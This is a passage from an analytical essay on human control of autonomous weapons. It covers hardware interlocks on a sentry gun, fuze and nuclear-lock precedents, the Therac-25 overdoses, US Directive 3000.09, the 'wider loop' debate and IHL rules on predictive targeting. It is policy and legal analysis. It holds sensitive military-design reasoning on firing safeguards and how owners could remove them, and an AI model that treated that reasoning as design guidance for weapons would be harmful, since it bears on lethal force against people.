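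The governor's logic is close to an interlock's, since it holds fire by default. But all its information comes from the perception software. If that software misclassifies a shepherd's stick as a rifle, the governor applies its rules correctly to false information. An interlock has no rules about who may be attacked and leaves that decision to the operator.

| Safeguard | Nobody does anything | Software takes a shepherd for a fighter | Software sends a firing command by mistake |
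|---|---|---|---|
| Software permission | No shot | Operator may notice | The same software has to block the shot |
| Stop button | Shot | Operator may notice, if there is time | Shot, unless the operator is quick enough |
| Ethical governor | Shot, if the rules allow it | Shot, if the rules allow attacks on fighters | Blocked only if the command passes through the governor |
| Hardware interlock | No shot | Operator may notice | No shot |

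The interlock beats a software permission only in the last column. It does nothing to help the operator recognise the shepherd.

### Fuzes, nuclear locks and the Therac-25

Gun crews already depend on hardware interlocks for their safety. A fuze sets off the explosive in a shell or bomb, and one that works too early can kill the people handling it. The American standard for fuze design, MIL-STD-1316, and its NATO counterpart therefore require at least two independent safety features, each of which can keep the fuze from arming. Different physical conditions must release them, and at least one of those conditions should arise only after launch. In an artillery shell, the conditions might be the shock of firing and the spin from the barrel. The American standard also limits the safety system's failure rate to one in a million before anyone deliberately starts the arming sequence.

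Fuze designers like to arm a shell on conditions such as spin, because no programming mistake can make a shell spin. An operator's approval is a weaker condition because it reaches the weapon as an electrical signal, which other electronics could also generate. To keep the approval independent, designers have to separate the signal's source and path from the rest of the system. An army also has less reason of its own to maintain an interlock on a sentry gun than a fuze, because a fuze protects the army that owns it, while the interlock mostly protects people on the other side of the fence.

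Permissive action links, the locks on American nuclear weapons, address the case where permission has to come from a person far away. By 1960 American nuclear bombs were loaded on allied aircraft in Europe, and members of Congress who toured the bases were alarmed at how poorly the bombs were protected against unauthorised use. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the nuclear weapons in Europe. A locked weapon cannot arm until somebody enters the right code, which the soldiers holding the weapon do not have. The sentry gun would need the same separation, with its targeting computer denied the code. But the code for a nuclear weapon releases it for use in general, whereas an anti-personnel interlock would need to tie the weapon to a target in some way.

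The strongest evidence for putting the barrier in hardware comes from the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died as a result. The standard account is Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's investigation, published in 1993.

The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine could treat patients with a weak electron beam or fire a far stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. If the strong beam came on without the target in its way, it hit the patient at full strength. Independent circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this on an older model, the Therac-20, but the manufacturer, AECL, left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software.

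In March 1986 an operator of a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for X-rays by mistake and corrected it within seconds. The screen showed the correction, but part of the software did not register it, and the strong beam used for X-rays hit the patient. The machine then paused with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not usefully explain, while the display indicated that he had received too small a dose. The operator was used to harmless faults, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again.

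Investigators later learned that the Therac-20 had the same software error as the Therac-25, but it had only blown fuses and tripped circuit breakers because the hardware stopped the beam. AECL could therefore infer very little about the software from years of safe use, since the hardware had also been protecting patients. An army could easily make the same mistake with a sentry gun if it took ten years without a wrongful shot, with an interlock fitted, as proof that the interlock was unnecessary.

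The Tyler accident is also evidence against relying solely on the operator. A trained operator deliberately approved the second dose because the machine had misinformed her.

### What an interlock would have to do

Proposals on autonomous weapons supply some of the requirements for an interlock that enforces operator control, but others have to come from safety engineering in other fields.

| Requirement | On the sentry gun | Where it comes from |
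|---|---|---|
| Independence | The targeting computer can neither complete the firing path nor create an approval | Inferred from fuzes, nuclear locks and the Therac-25 |
| One approval for one target | The operator approves an attack on this man, and must act again for the next | Proposals on autonomous weapons |
| Expiry | An approval that the gun has not used lapses after a short time | Inferred from devices such as the dead man's handle on trains |
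| Safe state | If the link fails, the gun attacks nobody new | US policy of 2012, and civilian fail-safe practice |
| Tamper-evident record | The gun and console keep a sealed log of what the operator saw and did | Proposals on autonomous weapons |

Gubrud and Altmann come closest to a full specification, but they do not ask for a separate barrier in the firing path. They want a human to decide on each use of force. They found the Pentagon's reference to an operator "selecting" a target too vague to guarantee that, and asked whether the operator must move a cursor over the target's image or could just say "Go" when there was only one candidate. They would require an unmistakable and undeniable act by the operator to start the attack, and another before it to select the target if there is any ambiguity. They would also consider prohibiting control through a brain-computer interface, where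 the operator's act might be only a thought.

Tying an approval to one man is the hardest of the requirements to meet in hardware. The interlock detects that the operator has acted, but not where the barrel is pointing. Suppose the operator approves an attack on a man with a rifle, and the tracking software then switches to the man beside him. The interlock will still complete the firing path, and the gun will shoot the wrong man. A designer can limit the damage by making each approval valid for only one short burst, and can give the operator a view along the barrel that does not depend on the targeting software.

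Gubrud and Altmann go further, requiring that the responsible commander be able to tell combatants from civilians without relying on target recognition, or even on preprocessing of the raw data, and hold fire if that is impossible. Read strictly, this would rule out much ordinary equipment, since every thermal camera processes its picture. The intention is still sound, because an operator who sees only a box labelled "hostile" cannot check the label.

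Their paper does not cover the expiry of approvals. Railways have long used the principle. A train driver must keep pressing a handle or pedal, and the train brakes if he collapses. An approval for a sentry gun could likewise last only as long as the operator holds down a switch. Without such a limit, if the approved target walked behind a wall and somebody else came out the other side, the approval would still be active and the gun could fire at the wrong person.

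The safe state depends on the machine. A train should stop and a radiotherapy beam should switch off, but an aircraft cannot simply stop, and a ship may sink if its missile defences shut down. Gubrud and Altmann would therefore exempt some defences against incoming projectiles, but they would still require these to wait for a human decision for as long as safety allows and never to attack people by themselves. If a gun that targets people fails, the people in front of it are nearly always safer if it stops firing, though the soldiers behind it may not be.

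The record would contain the picture the operator saw, the commands he gave and a video of his hands on the controls. The operator and commander would have to carry physical keys that identified them, and the weapon would not work without these keys. A device with an openly published design, which Gubrud and Altmann call a "glass box", would compute a short code from the record and store the code with the time. Altering a single bit of the record afterwards would produce a different code. A similar device on the weapon would log the moment of firing, so that an investigator could see whether the approval came before the shot. Gubrud and Altmann intended this system mainly as evidence that states were keeping to a treaty. It would reveal an unapproved shot only afterwards, which is one reason to want a barrier as well.

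### When the link fails

The United States once had an explicit rule about lost communications for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the original version of Directive 3000.09, required designers to ensure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapon would not by itself select and attack a target that an authorised human operator had not previously selected.

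Under the clause, a drone that lost its link could still finish an attack on a tank that its operator had already picked, much as drones with last-mile autonomy do in Ukraine, but it could not search for another tank.

The 2023 version, which replaced the original, omits the clause. The closest remaining provision is a general requirement that weapons complete their attacks within limits, including time and area, that match what the commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do so must end the attack or get further input from the operator. The Department of Defense also lists degraded communications among possible causes of failure, and wants designers to reduce the probability and consequences of failures. Neither version requires a physical barrier in the firing path.

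The drafters may have thought the old clause redundant. A weapon that picked a new target after losing its link would be attacking a target no operator had selected, so it would not fit the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. But the definition depends on what the weapon is intended to do, while the old clause specified what it must be unable to do after losing its link. The older wording is a much better model for an interlock. A requirement to stay within a set time and area would not stop a drone from choosing a new target inside that area before the time ran out.

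Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised a related deletion. The 2012 text required weapons robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", and the new text dropped those words. A Pentagon official said this was for technical accuracy, and that the word "control" had caused confusion. The new directive still calls for protection against tampering and against interference by unauthorised parties, so the change may matter less than it seems.

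The directive's wording may soon change again. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. The update was still pending when Just Security wrote about it in late July, and no new version seems to have appeared since.

### How much a second barrier adds

Suppose the sentry gun has two barriers against a shot that nobody approved: a check in the software and a separate interlock. Each of them fails to block a faulty firing command once in 1,000 times. These numbers are made up, but they are convenient. If the barriers fail independently, the chance that both fail on the same occasion is

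0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

This is why engineers like having two barriers. The calculation assumes, however, that the barriers fail independently, which is rarely quite true. Both may draw power from the same supply, the same technician may have wired both wrongly, or a lightning strike may have damaged both.

Now suppose that 5% of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables both. Reliability engineers call this share the beta factor. The shared causes contribute 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million. The other 95% of failures remain independent and contribute (0.95 × 0.001)², or about 0.9 in a million. The total is about 51 in a million, roughly fifty times what it would be if all failures were independent.

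A force of 1,000 such guns, each producing one faulty command a day, would fire roughly one unapproved burst every three years if the barriers were independent. With the 5% overlap, it would fire about 19 a year. One faulty command per gun per day is a pessimistic assumption that would require very bad software.

| Arrangement | Joint failures per million faulty commands |
|---|---|
| Two barriers, fully independent | 1 |
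| Two barriers, 5% of failures share a cause | 51 |
| Three barriers, the same 5% disables all three | 50 |
| Two barriers, each ten times as reliable, 5% shared | 5 |
| Two barriers, only 0.5% of failures shared | 6 |

A third barrier with the same weakness adds almost no protection. Cutting the overlap between the barriers' failures to a tenth of its size helps nearly as much as making both barriers ten times as reliable, and may well be easier. This is the practical reason to give the barriers separate power, wiring and suppliers, and to build the interlock from something simple instead of adding a second computer that runs similar code. If the second barrier is another check inside the targeting program, the overlap could be far more than 5%, and the pair might be hardly better than one barrier.

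Extra barriers also block more approved shots. If each barrier wrongly blocks an approved shot once in 1,000 times, two in a row will block about two in 1,000. A soldier under attack will notice these failures sooner than a reduction in unapproved shots.

Calculations like these deserve some suspicion. AECL's safety analysis of the Therac-25 put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion. It gave no convincing justification for that figure and left out software mistakes. Such calculations also cover only accidents, not deliberate acts by an intruder who wants the gun to fire or an owner who has decided to do without the operator.

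### What the operator's act proves

Even an interlock that works perfectly proves only that someone operated a switch, not that they looked at the picture, understood it or had any real freedom to refuse.

The American delegation shared Article 36's worry about this in the expert talks in Geneva. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes the delegation's statement that an operator who reflexively pressed a button to approve the weapon's recommendations would be "exercising little, if any, judgment over the use of force". The delegation was arguing that states should talk about human judgement rather than "control", and it added that automation can be a way of carrying out a human's judgement.

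Operators can approve reflexively, but this is a weak objection to interlocks themselves. It is a reason to give operators better information, more time and fewer alarms. Puscas makes a similar point about interfaces in general, which work as a means of control only if people can use them to do what they want and have had adequate training. We can't determine from an interlock's wiring diagram how often operators accept a machine's suggestions without really checking them, because that depends on the operators.

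### Owners can take interlocks out

A state that fits an interlock can also remove it, because it has the weapon, the design drawings and the means to modify it. This is the most serious limit if the interlock is meant to reassure other states.

Even nuclear locks depend on how seriously their owners take them. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, claimed that for years the Air Force had set the unlock codes for its Minuteman missiles to a row of zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denied it. If Blair was right, the locks guaranteed nothing during those years, even though they were installed.

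There are already signs that armed forces may want to do without the operator. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the American military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The new text describes humans initiating actions today and a future move to systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. It adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. That can be true of current practice, but a weapon bought today may still be in service when the policy changes.

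A hardware interlock would slow a force that wanted to let its guns fire without an operator's permission. If only software required that permission, the force could remove the requirement from 10,000 guns overnight with one update, and nobody outside would see the change. Removing a physical interlock means visiting each gun with tools, and it leaves traces that an inspector or a reluctant sergeant might notice. The delay and the traces are useful, particularly in a crisis, when a government might regret an order within days. But an interlock would not stop a government determined to remove it, or one that had never fitted interlocks.

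### Approvals that go stale

An interlock can guarantee that an approval came before the shot, but the approval may be out of date when the shot lands. For the sentry gun, the time between the two can be very short. If the operator has to hold the switch until the gun fires, and a man drops his rifle and raises his hands, the operator can stop the shot by releasing the switch, provided the operator sees him in time.

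A drone widens the gap between approval and impact. The drones in Ukraine's September 2026 tests had to lock on from at least 500 metres away. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 18 seconds to cover that distance, which is long enough for a person on foot to surrender. An interlock could require fresh approval just before impact, but an enemy could then defeat the weapon by jamming the approval signal. An approval that stays valid long enough to survive jamming also leaves time for the target to surrender before impact. No design avoids this trade-off entirely. Long-range artillery has the same weakness, since a howitzer shell may be in the air for longer than 18 seconds.

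Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. A commander has approved the attack, and the formation seems to satisfy the American definition of a specific target group. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and it is unclear whether the commander would be responsible for an unlawful strike that followed.

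An interlock that checked only for an approval at launch would have let the whole attack go ahead. One that tied the approval to the formation would have to rely on the drones' own software to detect that the formation no longer existed. A time limit is cruder but does not depend on that software. A clock separate from the targeting computer could cancel the approval after ten minutes, and somebody would then have to look at the scattered tanks and decide again.

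## The case that human judgement before activation is enough

Supporters of the wider loop point out that every approval comes before the force lands, whether by half a second or 20 minutes. They think a careful decision made an hour ahead can be better than a hurried one made at the trigger, and that the law requires sound human judgement but doesn't specify when someone must exercise it.

### The wider loop

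The idea comes from the Netherlands, where two bodies that advise the government, one on foreign policy and the other on international law, published a joint report called *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Need for Meaningful Human Control* in October 2015. The report's definition of an autonomous weapon already includes a human decision. Under that definition, the weapon selects and attacks targets that match predefined criteria after a human has decided to deploy it, and nobody can stop the attack once it has begun.

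The Dutch advisers distinguished the narrow loop, in which the weapon finds a matching target and attacks it, from the wider loop around it. In the wider loop, people decide what kind of target to hit, choose a weapon, settle where and when to use it, and estimate the likely harm to civilians. The advisers thought these people have meaningful human control if they know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings, even though the machine picks the particular target. They opposed a moratorium. Welsh's Draft B later turned their idea into a treaty text.

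The strongest argument for relying on judgement before activation is that planners can learn more than the operator can. Officers planning the defence of the base could study weeks of drone footage, ask a lawyer, talk to the villagers and test the sentry gun's targeting on volunteers carrying rakes. The operator who gets an alarm at 1:40 a.m. has a grainy picture and a few seconds. Most of what makes an attack lawful or unlawful, such as whether villagers use the road and whether the gun's bullets could reach their houses, is easier to find out beforehand. The operator can rarely make up for bad planning, and may have little to add when the planning was good.

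### What the Pentagon requires

The United States has a similar, detailed policy, though it does not use the Dutch phrase. Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It does not define "appropriate", and according to Just Security, the American mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that this vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on where the weapon operates.

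In the expert talks, American officials have said that human judgement means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a particular valley for one hour can therefore meet the standard without approving each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the directive's 2023 revision, notes that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", and reports finding that phrase nowhere in Pentagon policy.

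The revised targeting doctrine that NDTV reported on has since used the phrase to describe current practice, and the directive would let the armed forces do more than that.

The main safeguard in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, archived in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, is a review by senior officials. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins, it must be approved by the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A similar panel must approve it again before troops receive it. The panel must be satisfied, among other things, that the weapon will work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Anyone who later authorises or operates the weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

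Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks, but only if they target "materiel", meaning objects. The semi-autonomous sentry gun would therefore be exempt, though it would need the review if it fired at people by itself, even with a supervisor watching. American policy does not ban autonomous anti-personnel weapons, but it subjects them to more scrutiny than weapons that shoot down rockets.

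It is hard to say how strict the review is. CSIS calls it "incredibly rigorous". Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the Pentagon's 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart for officials and a working group to manage the process, but no major new limits on autonomous weapons. It quoted a description of the revision as "not a major policy change". A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the panel has ever rejected a weapon, or whether anyone has asked it to approve one that targets people.

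The deputy secretary of defense can also waive most of the review when the military need is urgent. Human Rights Watch wants the reviews to be transparent and waivers to be rare, and notes that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones extensively. One legislative provision, reproduced by AGORA, would require the Pentagon to tell Congress about a waiver within 30 days and explain why it was needed and how long it would last. Such oversight matters more for the wider loop than under a policy that requires an operator's approval, because nearly all the wider loop's protection comes from decisions that the public never sees.

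The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive by 3 September and a new review every year. No new text had been reported by early December, so the 2023 version is probably still in force, though the Pentagon could have revised it quietly, as it did with its targeting doctrine. The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed. A supervised gun that fires by itself could meet that definition, so an update that followed the memorandum would be unlikely to require an operator's approval.

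Some senior American officials have said that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, which is one source of pressure against the campaigners' position (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

### Who selects the target

Autonomous weapons are by definition weapons that select targets, but people select them too, according to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026). Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, argues that selection is a process in which people repeatedly narrow a pool of candidates until they approve some of them for attack.

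He takes his model from NATO's targeting doctrine, where planned attacks go through six phases. Applied loosely to the sentry gun, the process might look like this:

1. Political leaders decide which armed group the country is fighting.
2. Headquarters decides that raiding parties near the base matter more than the group's supply lines.
3. Intelligence officers work out which paths the raiders use and when.
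4. The base commander limits the gun to the ground inside the fence, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.
5. The gun finds a warm, upright body there and fires at it.

Sari expects that, for the foreseeable future, autonomous weapons will do only a few tasks near the end of the targeting process, such as matching a body against a target profile, because a weapon carries far less computing power and information than a headquarters. If "selecting" a target includes choosing the category, humans and the machine do it together. If it means only finding a member of that category, the machine does it alone, but the word then leaves out most of the targeting process. Sari would prefer definitions to focus on how the operator and machine divide the work.

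This corrects the picture of a robot wandering about and deciding whom to kill, but four rounds of narrowing by humans can still leave a hundred possible targets, and the machine chooses among them. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the chair of the CCW expert group said in September 2026 that a particular formation picked out by the people planning an attack is a specific group of targets. He said that if they name only a category and the weapon determines which members of it to attack, the weapon still falls within the expert group's working description of an autonomous weapon.

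Sari himself concludes that nobody can fully fulfil the duty to verify targets when activating an autonomous weapon, which is also a problem for the view that judgement before activation is enough. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful. Sari divides this duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding what the target is in law, and establishing which person or object the attack will hit. The last part is impossible until somebody or something has found that person or object.

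The ICRC holds that the user must judge every strike before activation, so the user has to verify that people who may not have arrived yet are lawful targets. If Sari is right, part of this verification happens after activation, and on an unsupervised weapon only the machine can do it. A defender of the wider loop who accepts Sari's account must therefore argue that a machine can lawfully finish a check that humans began, which the ICRC denies. The timing also affects the rule against disproportionate harm to civilians, because a commander can't weigh that harm against the value of destroying a target before she knows what the target is.

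### Instructions written in advance

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt proposes a way to make the early decision more careful. She suggests that commanders should write an "advance control directive" for an autonomous weapon, stating what it may do and who answers for it. The idea comes from medicine, where patients use advance care directives to record which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Doctors can then follow a decision the patient made calmly, perhaps years before.

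She is thinking of situations where people make poor decisions in real time. A swarm may present too many decisions at once, and a missile defence may need a decision sooner than anyone can make it. On an underwater drone's long patrol, almost nothing happens for weeks, so its supervisor stops paying attention. Before signing the directive, commanders would take part in trials and exercises, and would rehearse with the weapon in simulations that slow down fast events and speed up slow ones, so they could think about each decision at a human pace. If the weapon later killed the wrong person, investigators could compare what it did with what the directive allowed.

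Devitt's proposed directive is better than a signature on a form because it makes the commander learn what the weapon does before taking responsibility for it. This would address part of the worry that nobody could foresee the gun's behaviour. Devitt offers only a method for drawing up such directives, and leaves others to specify the legal limits and assess the risks for each weapon.

But the comparison with medicine has two weaknesses. First, a patient makes decisions about her own body, while a commander's directive puts other people at risk without their consent. Second, a doctor is present when a patient's directive takes effect, while an unsupervised gun follows its instructions with nobody there to notice that they no longer fit. If the patient wrote "no ventilator" with a terminal illness in mind and then has a severe but treatable allergic reaction, the doctor can consider whether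 she meant it to apply. Even with doctors present, Angela Fagerlin and Carl Schneider argued in 2004, living wills had largely failed, partly because people are poor at predicting what they will want in situations they have never experienced.

### Machines that are never afraid

Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, gives a more ambitious reason for leaving the last step to a machine. Soldiers get frightened, tired and angry, and a soldier who waits to be sure may be killed. An army can accept losing a machine, so its designers can make it hold fire until the evidence is strong, even if the enemy then destroys it.

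There is good evidence that the standard set by human soldiers is low. In a 2006 survey by the US Army's mental health advisory team, about a tenth of the soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted mistreating non-combatants, and the angriest were roughly twice as likely to have done so. Only 47% of the soldiers agreed that all non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Stress can also distort what people perceive. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer had recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported it was descending towards them.

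If a machine could reliably do better than this, requiring a human at the trigger would lead to more innocent deaths. The White House memorandum makes a milder claim, that AI can enable precise operations that minimise harm to civilians, but it offers no evidence. No published trial seems to have compared how well an autonomous weapon and human operators tell lawful from unlawful human targets in combat. Arkin presented his idea as a goal for research, and supported a moratorium until machines could meet it.

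Much of the benefit also comes from taking the soldier out of danger, and a semi-autonomous gun does that too. An operator in a bunker two kilometres away can safely let a suspicious man come closer. Autonomy also removes the effects of the operator's tiredness, boredom or hatred, which is worth something, but it removes his ability to notice what the programmers did not expect. And if the software mistakes a crutch for a rifle, every gun with that software will probably make the same mistake, whereas twenty operators might each make a different one.

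The evidence supports using software to block bad shots more strongly than it supports letting software fire on its own. An army could fit a gun with software that stops it from firing at anyone classified as a child, even if the operator presses the switch.

### States that prefer existing law

Türkiye clearly stated the wider-loop position on the last evening of the expert group's September 2026 session. Its delegate said that the draft report's references to control and human judgement created no legal standards beyond existing IHL, and that nobody should read them as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye was ready to join a consensus on that understanding, but opposed treating the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. It also said that the text should not affect legitimate research and industry or oblige anyone to share source code.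 Turkish companies make armed drones, including the Kargu-2, so Türkiye also has a commercial interest.

The United States has long argued that IHL already governs autonomous weapons and that states should clarify how it applies instead of negotiating a new treaty. Russia takes a similar view. It accepts that humans should keep control but wants each state to decide how. It has also argued that highly automated weapons can reduce mistakes caused by an operator's mental state.

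These governments reasonably argue that the duties to distinguish fighters from civilians and to take precautions apply whatever the weapon is, so a commander who sends out a gun that cannot be used in line with them is already acting unlawfully. A new rule tied to one kind of technology might go out of date, or prohibit a weapon that would have spared civilians. Requiring direct control in every phase would also rule out weapons that almost everyone accepts, such as artillery shells, which nobody steers after firing.

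But saying that existing law is enough does not settle what it requires, because the law is not the same for every state. Türkiye pointed out that it has not joined Additional Protocol I, which contains the detailed rule on verifying targets, and that it did not accept the draft's wording as settled customary law, which would bind it anyway. The United States has not joined the protocol either. Sari, however, considers the duty to verify targets customary. Even states that accept the duty can disagree about whether it ends at activation, as Sari and the ICRC do, and the answer determines whether an unsupervised gun is lawful.

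### A medic enters the riverbed

The position is easiest to test when the planning is good. Suppose the base commander learns that a raiding party will cross a dry riverbed between 2 and 3 a.m. Nobody lives nearby, and drones have watched the riverbed for three nights and seen only armed men. She activates an autonomous gun to cover the riverbed for that hour, with "person" as the target profile. The raiders arrive at 2:20. The gun wounds two of them, and the others retreat. At 2:31 an enemy medic climbs down the bank, kneels beside one of the wounded men and opens his bag.

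The law protects the medic as well as the wounded men, because medical personnel who do only medical work are not lawful targets. The medic wears a red cross on his arm, but the gun's thermal camera registers heat, not colour, so the gun detects only another person in the riverbed and fires.

| What matters | What the commander can do before 2 a.m. | What has changed by 2:31 |
|---|---|---|
| Houses and roads nearby | Check maps and footage | Nothing |
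| Where the bullets can go | Limit the gun's arc and range | Nothing |
| Who uses the riverbed | Watch it for three nights | A medic has come |
| Whether the raiders are still fighting | Expect them to be armed and hostile | Two are wounded and defenceless |
| Whether the newcomer is protected | Expect a medic if there are casualties | A person could probably tell from what he is doing |

Planning works well for the upper rows, which concern places and the weapon itself. It works less well for facts about people. A shorter period helps, and some invented numbers give an idea of how much. Suppose protected people wander into the riverbed at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that at least one arrives while the gun is active is

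1 − e^(−t/10),

where *t* is the number of hours. That comes to about 55% over an eight-hour night, 10% in one hour, 1.7% in ten minutes and less than 0.1% in thirty seconds.

But the medic comes because the gun has wounded somebody, so the calculation holds only until the first burst. After that, it may be close to certain that a protected person is in the riverbed, since the wounded are already there. The commander could not have known that the medic would come at 2:31, but she could easily have foreseen that someone would come for the wounded. So this is a failure of planning as well as of the machine, and a stricter reading of the wider loop would have required her to allow for it.

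An hour of mortar fire could have killed the medic too, just as a shell can kill a man who surrenders while it is in the air. But a mortar crew aiming at raiders would hit the medic incidentally, whereas the gun picks him out and aims at him. An observer, if one is watching the riverbed, can also tell the crew to stop.

### How tight the limits would have to be

The ICRC replies that a person's status can change after activation, even when the weapon's use is limited in area and time. In the riverbed example, the commander would have to decide at 2 a.m. whether it would be lawful to shoot a man kneeling over a casualty at 2:30.

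The reply is to tighten the limits until this gap nearly disappears, as with the weapon that an officer activates for thirty seconds in a trench she is watching. The commander could wait until a drone showed her the raiders in the riverbed, then activate the gun for one minute. The gun could switch off after its first burst and fire again only if someone looked at the riverbed and reactivated it. The medic would then be safe from a gun acting alone, and so would the wounded men once the burst had ended. A raider who threw down his rifle during that minute would still be in danger, as he would be under shellfire.

 

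Limits this tight make the gun a different kind of weapon. The commander has seen the raiders and chosen them as a group, and the gun determines only which of them to shoot first. The raiders would probably count as a specific group of targets that humans had determined, under the expert group chair's explanation, and the Pentagon would probably call the gun semi-autonomous. A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons might not cover it, depending on how the treaty defined selection. The two camps therefore disagree less about this version of the gun than one would expect from their slogans.

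They still disagree sharply about the version that waits all night for whoever comes. That version is also the most useful to an army, because it needs no drone overhead, no radio link and nobody awake. A rule that relied on limits instead of a ban would have to set how long an advance judgement stays valid, and Sari notes that a 2021 study by Vincent Boulanin, Laura Bruun and Netta Goussac for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute treated this as an open question. Without a fixed time limit, or at least a requirement to look again after each burst, a government could describe both one minute in the riverbed and eight hours beside the road as limited in time.

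## Targeting people on a prediction

A time limit restricts when the roadside gun may fire, but not the grounds for choosing a target among the people who pass. So far those grounds have been things a sensor can detect, such as a warm body inside the fence. Armies now also have software that combines phone records, camera footage and old intelligence reports to estimate who someone is or what they will do. Predictive targeting means choosing people to attack based on such estimates rather than on observed hostile conduct.

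Suppose a man walks past a base four nights in a row. He has changed his phone twice this month, and his cousin belongs to the armed group that raids the base. An analyst might use these facts to argue that the man is a member of the group, that he is attacking the base now, or that he will attack it later. A single "threat score" can fail to distinguish these claims, although the law treats them very differently.

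### What makes a person a lawful target

International humanitarian law classes a state's soldiers as combatants because they belong to its armed forces. The enemy may therefore attack them without predicting what they will do, even while they are asleep or cooking. The exceptions are medics, chaplains, and soldiers who have surrendered, been captured or been incapacitated by wounds or sickness.

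It is harder to identify who may be attacked in an armed group, because fighters often wear no uniform and some members never fight. According to Article 36, an enemy may attack the members who have a "continuous combat function". The term comes from the ICRC's 2009 guidance and means a lasting role in the group's fighting, which includes preparing and commanding attacks. On the ICRC's reading, people who only recruit, raise money or make propaganda for the group remain civilians.

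The guidance does not bind states, and several military lawyers have rejected this part of it. Kenneth Watkin, formerly Canada's most senior military lawyer, objected that it lets an enemy attack an army's cooks and supply clerks but not an armed group's, which favours the side without uniforms. Israel's army, the IDF, also takes a broader view of who can be attacked. It told the Guardian in 2024 that anyone identified as a member of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, is a lawful target, and that all law-abiding countries follow this rule. It did not mention the person's function. A Hamas rocket crew is a lawful target under both views, but the mechanic who repairs its trucks may be a lawful target only under the broader one.

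Everyone else is a civilian and is protected from attack except while taking a direct part in hostilities. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito and Godsoe, 2026) discusses the ICRC's test for direct participation, which has three parts that must all be met. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations, or to kill, injure or destroy what the law protects. It must cause that harm directly, normally in one causal step, or be an integral part of an operation that does. Its purpose must also be to help one side against the other. Burying a bomb in the road meets the test, but selling food to the person who buries it does not, because the sale is too many steps away from the harm.

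The ICRC also counts preparing for a particular attack and travelling to it as direct participation in hostilities. If soldiers see a man carrying a bomb towards a road where he plans to bury it, he is already taking part, and they need not wait for him to start digging before they target him.

A forecast alone does not make someone a lawful target. If software predicts that the man will plant a bomb next week, he is still a civilian today, however high the estimated probability. The soldiers may have good reason to watch him, stop and search him, or perhaps detain him. Governments sometimes argue that their country may use force before an enemy attacks, but even if they are right, IHL limits whom their soldiers may kill.

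The law also does not specify how certain an attacker must be about membership. No treaty gives a percentage, and according to Article 36, lawyers have not settled what evidence is needed to overcome the presumption of civilian status.

Police work under a stricter standard, which does not allow them to kill someone for belonging to a group. Human Rights Watch relies on the United Nations' Basic Principles of 1990. These allow officers to use firearms against people in self-defence or to defend others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life, or to arrest a person who presents such a danger or prevent their escape. Officers may kill intentionally only when it is strictly unavoidable in order to protect life.

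This test requires a judgement about only the next few moments, based on what a particular person is doing. A border guard who sees a man aim a pistol at a colleague may shoot him, but an 80% chance on the guard's screen that the man is a smuggler would not justify shooting.

| Claim about the man | In armed conflict | In policing |
|---|---|---|
| He is a soldier, or has a fighting role in an armed group | Lawful target, unless he is out of the fight or specially protected | No ground for lethal force |
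| He is taking part in an attack, or is on his way to one | Lawful target while he does so | Lethal force only if the threat to life is imminent and nothing less will stop it |
| He will attack at some later time | No ground for attack | No ground for lethal force |

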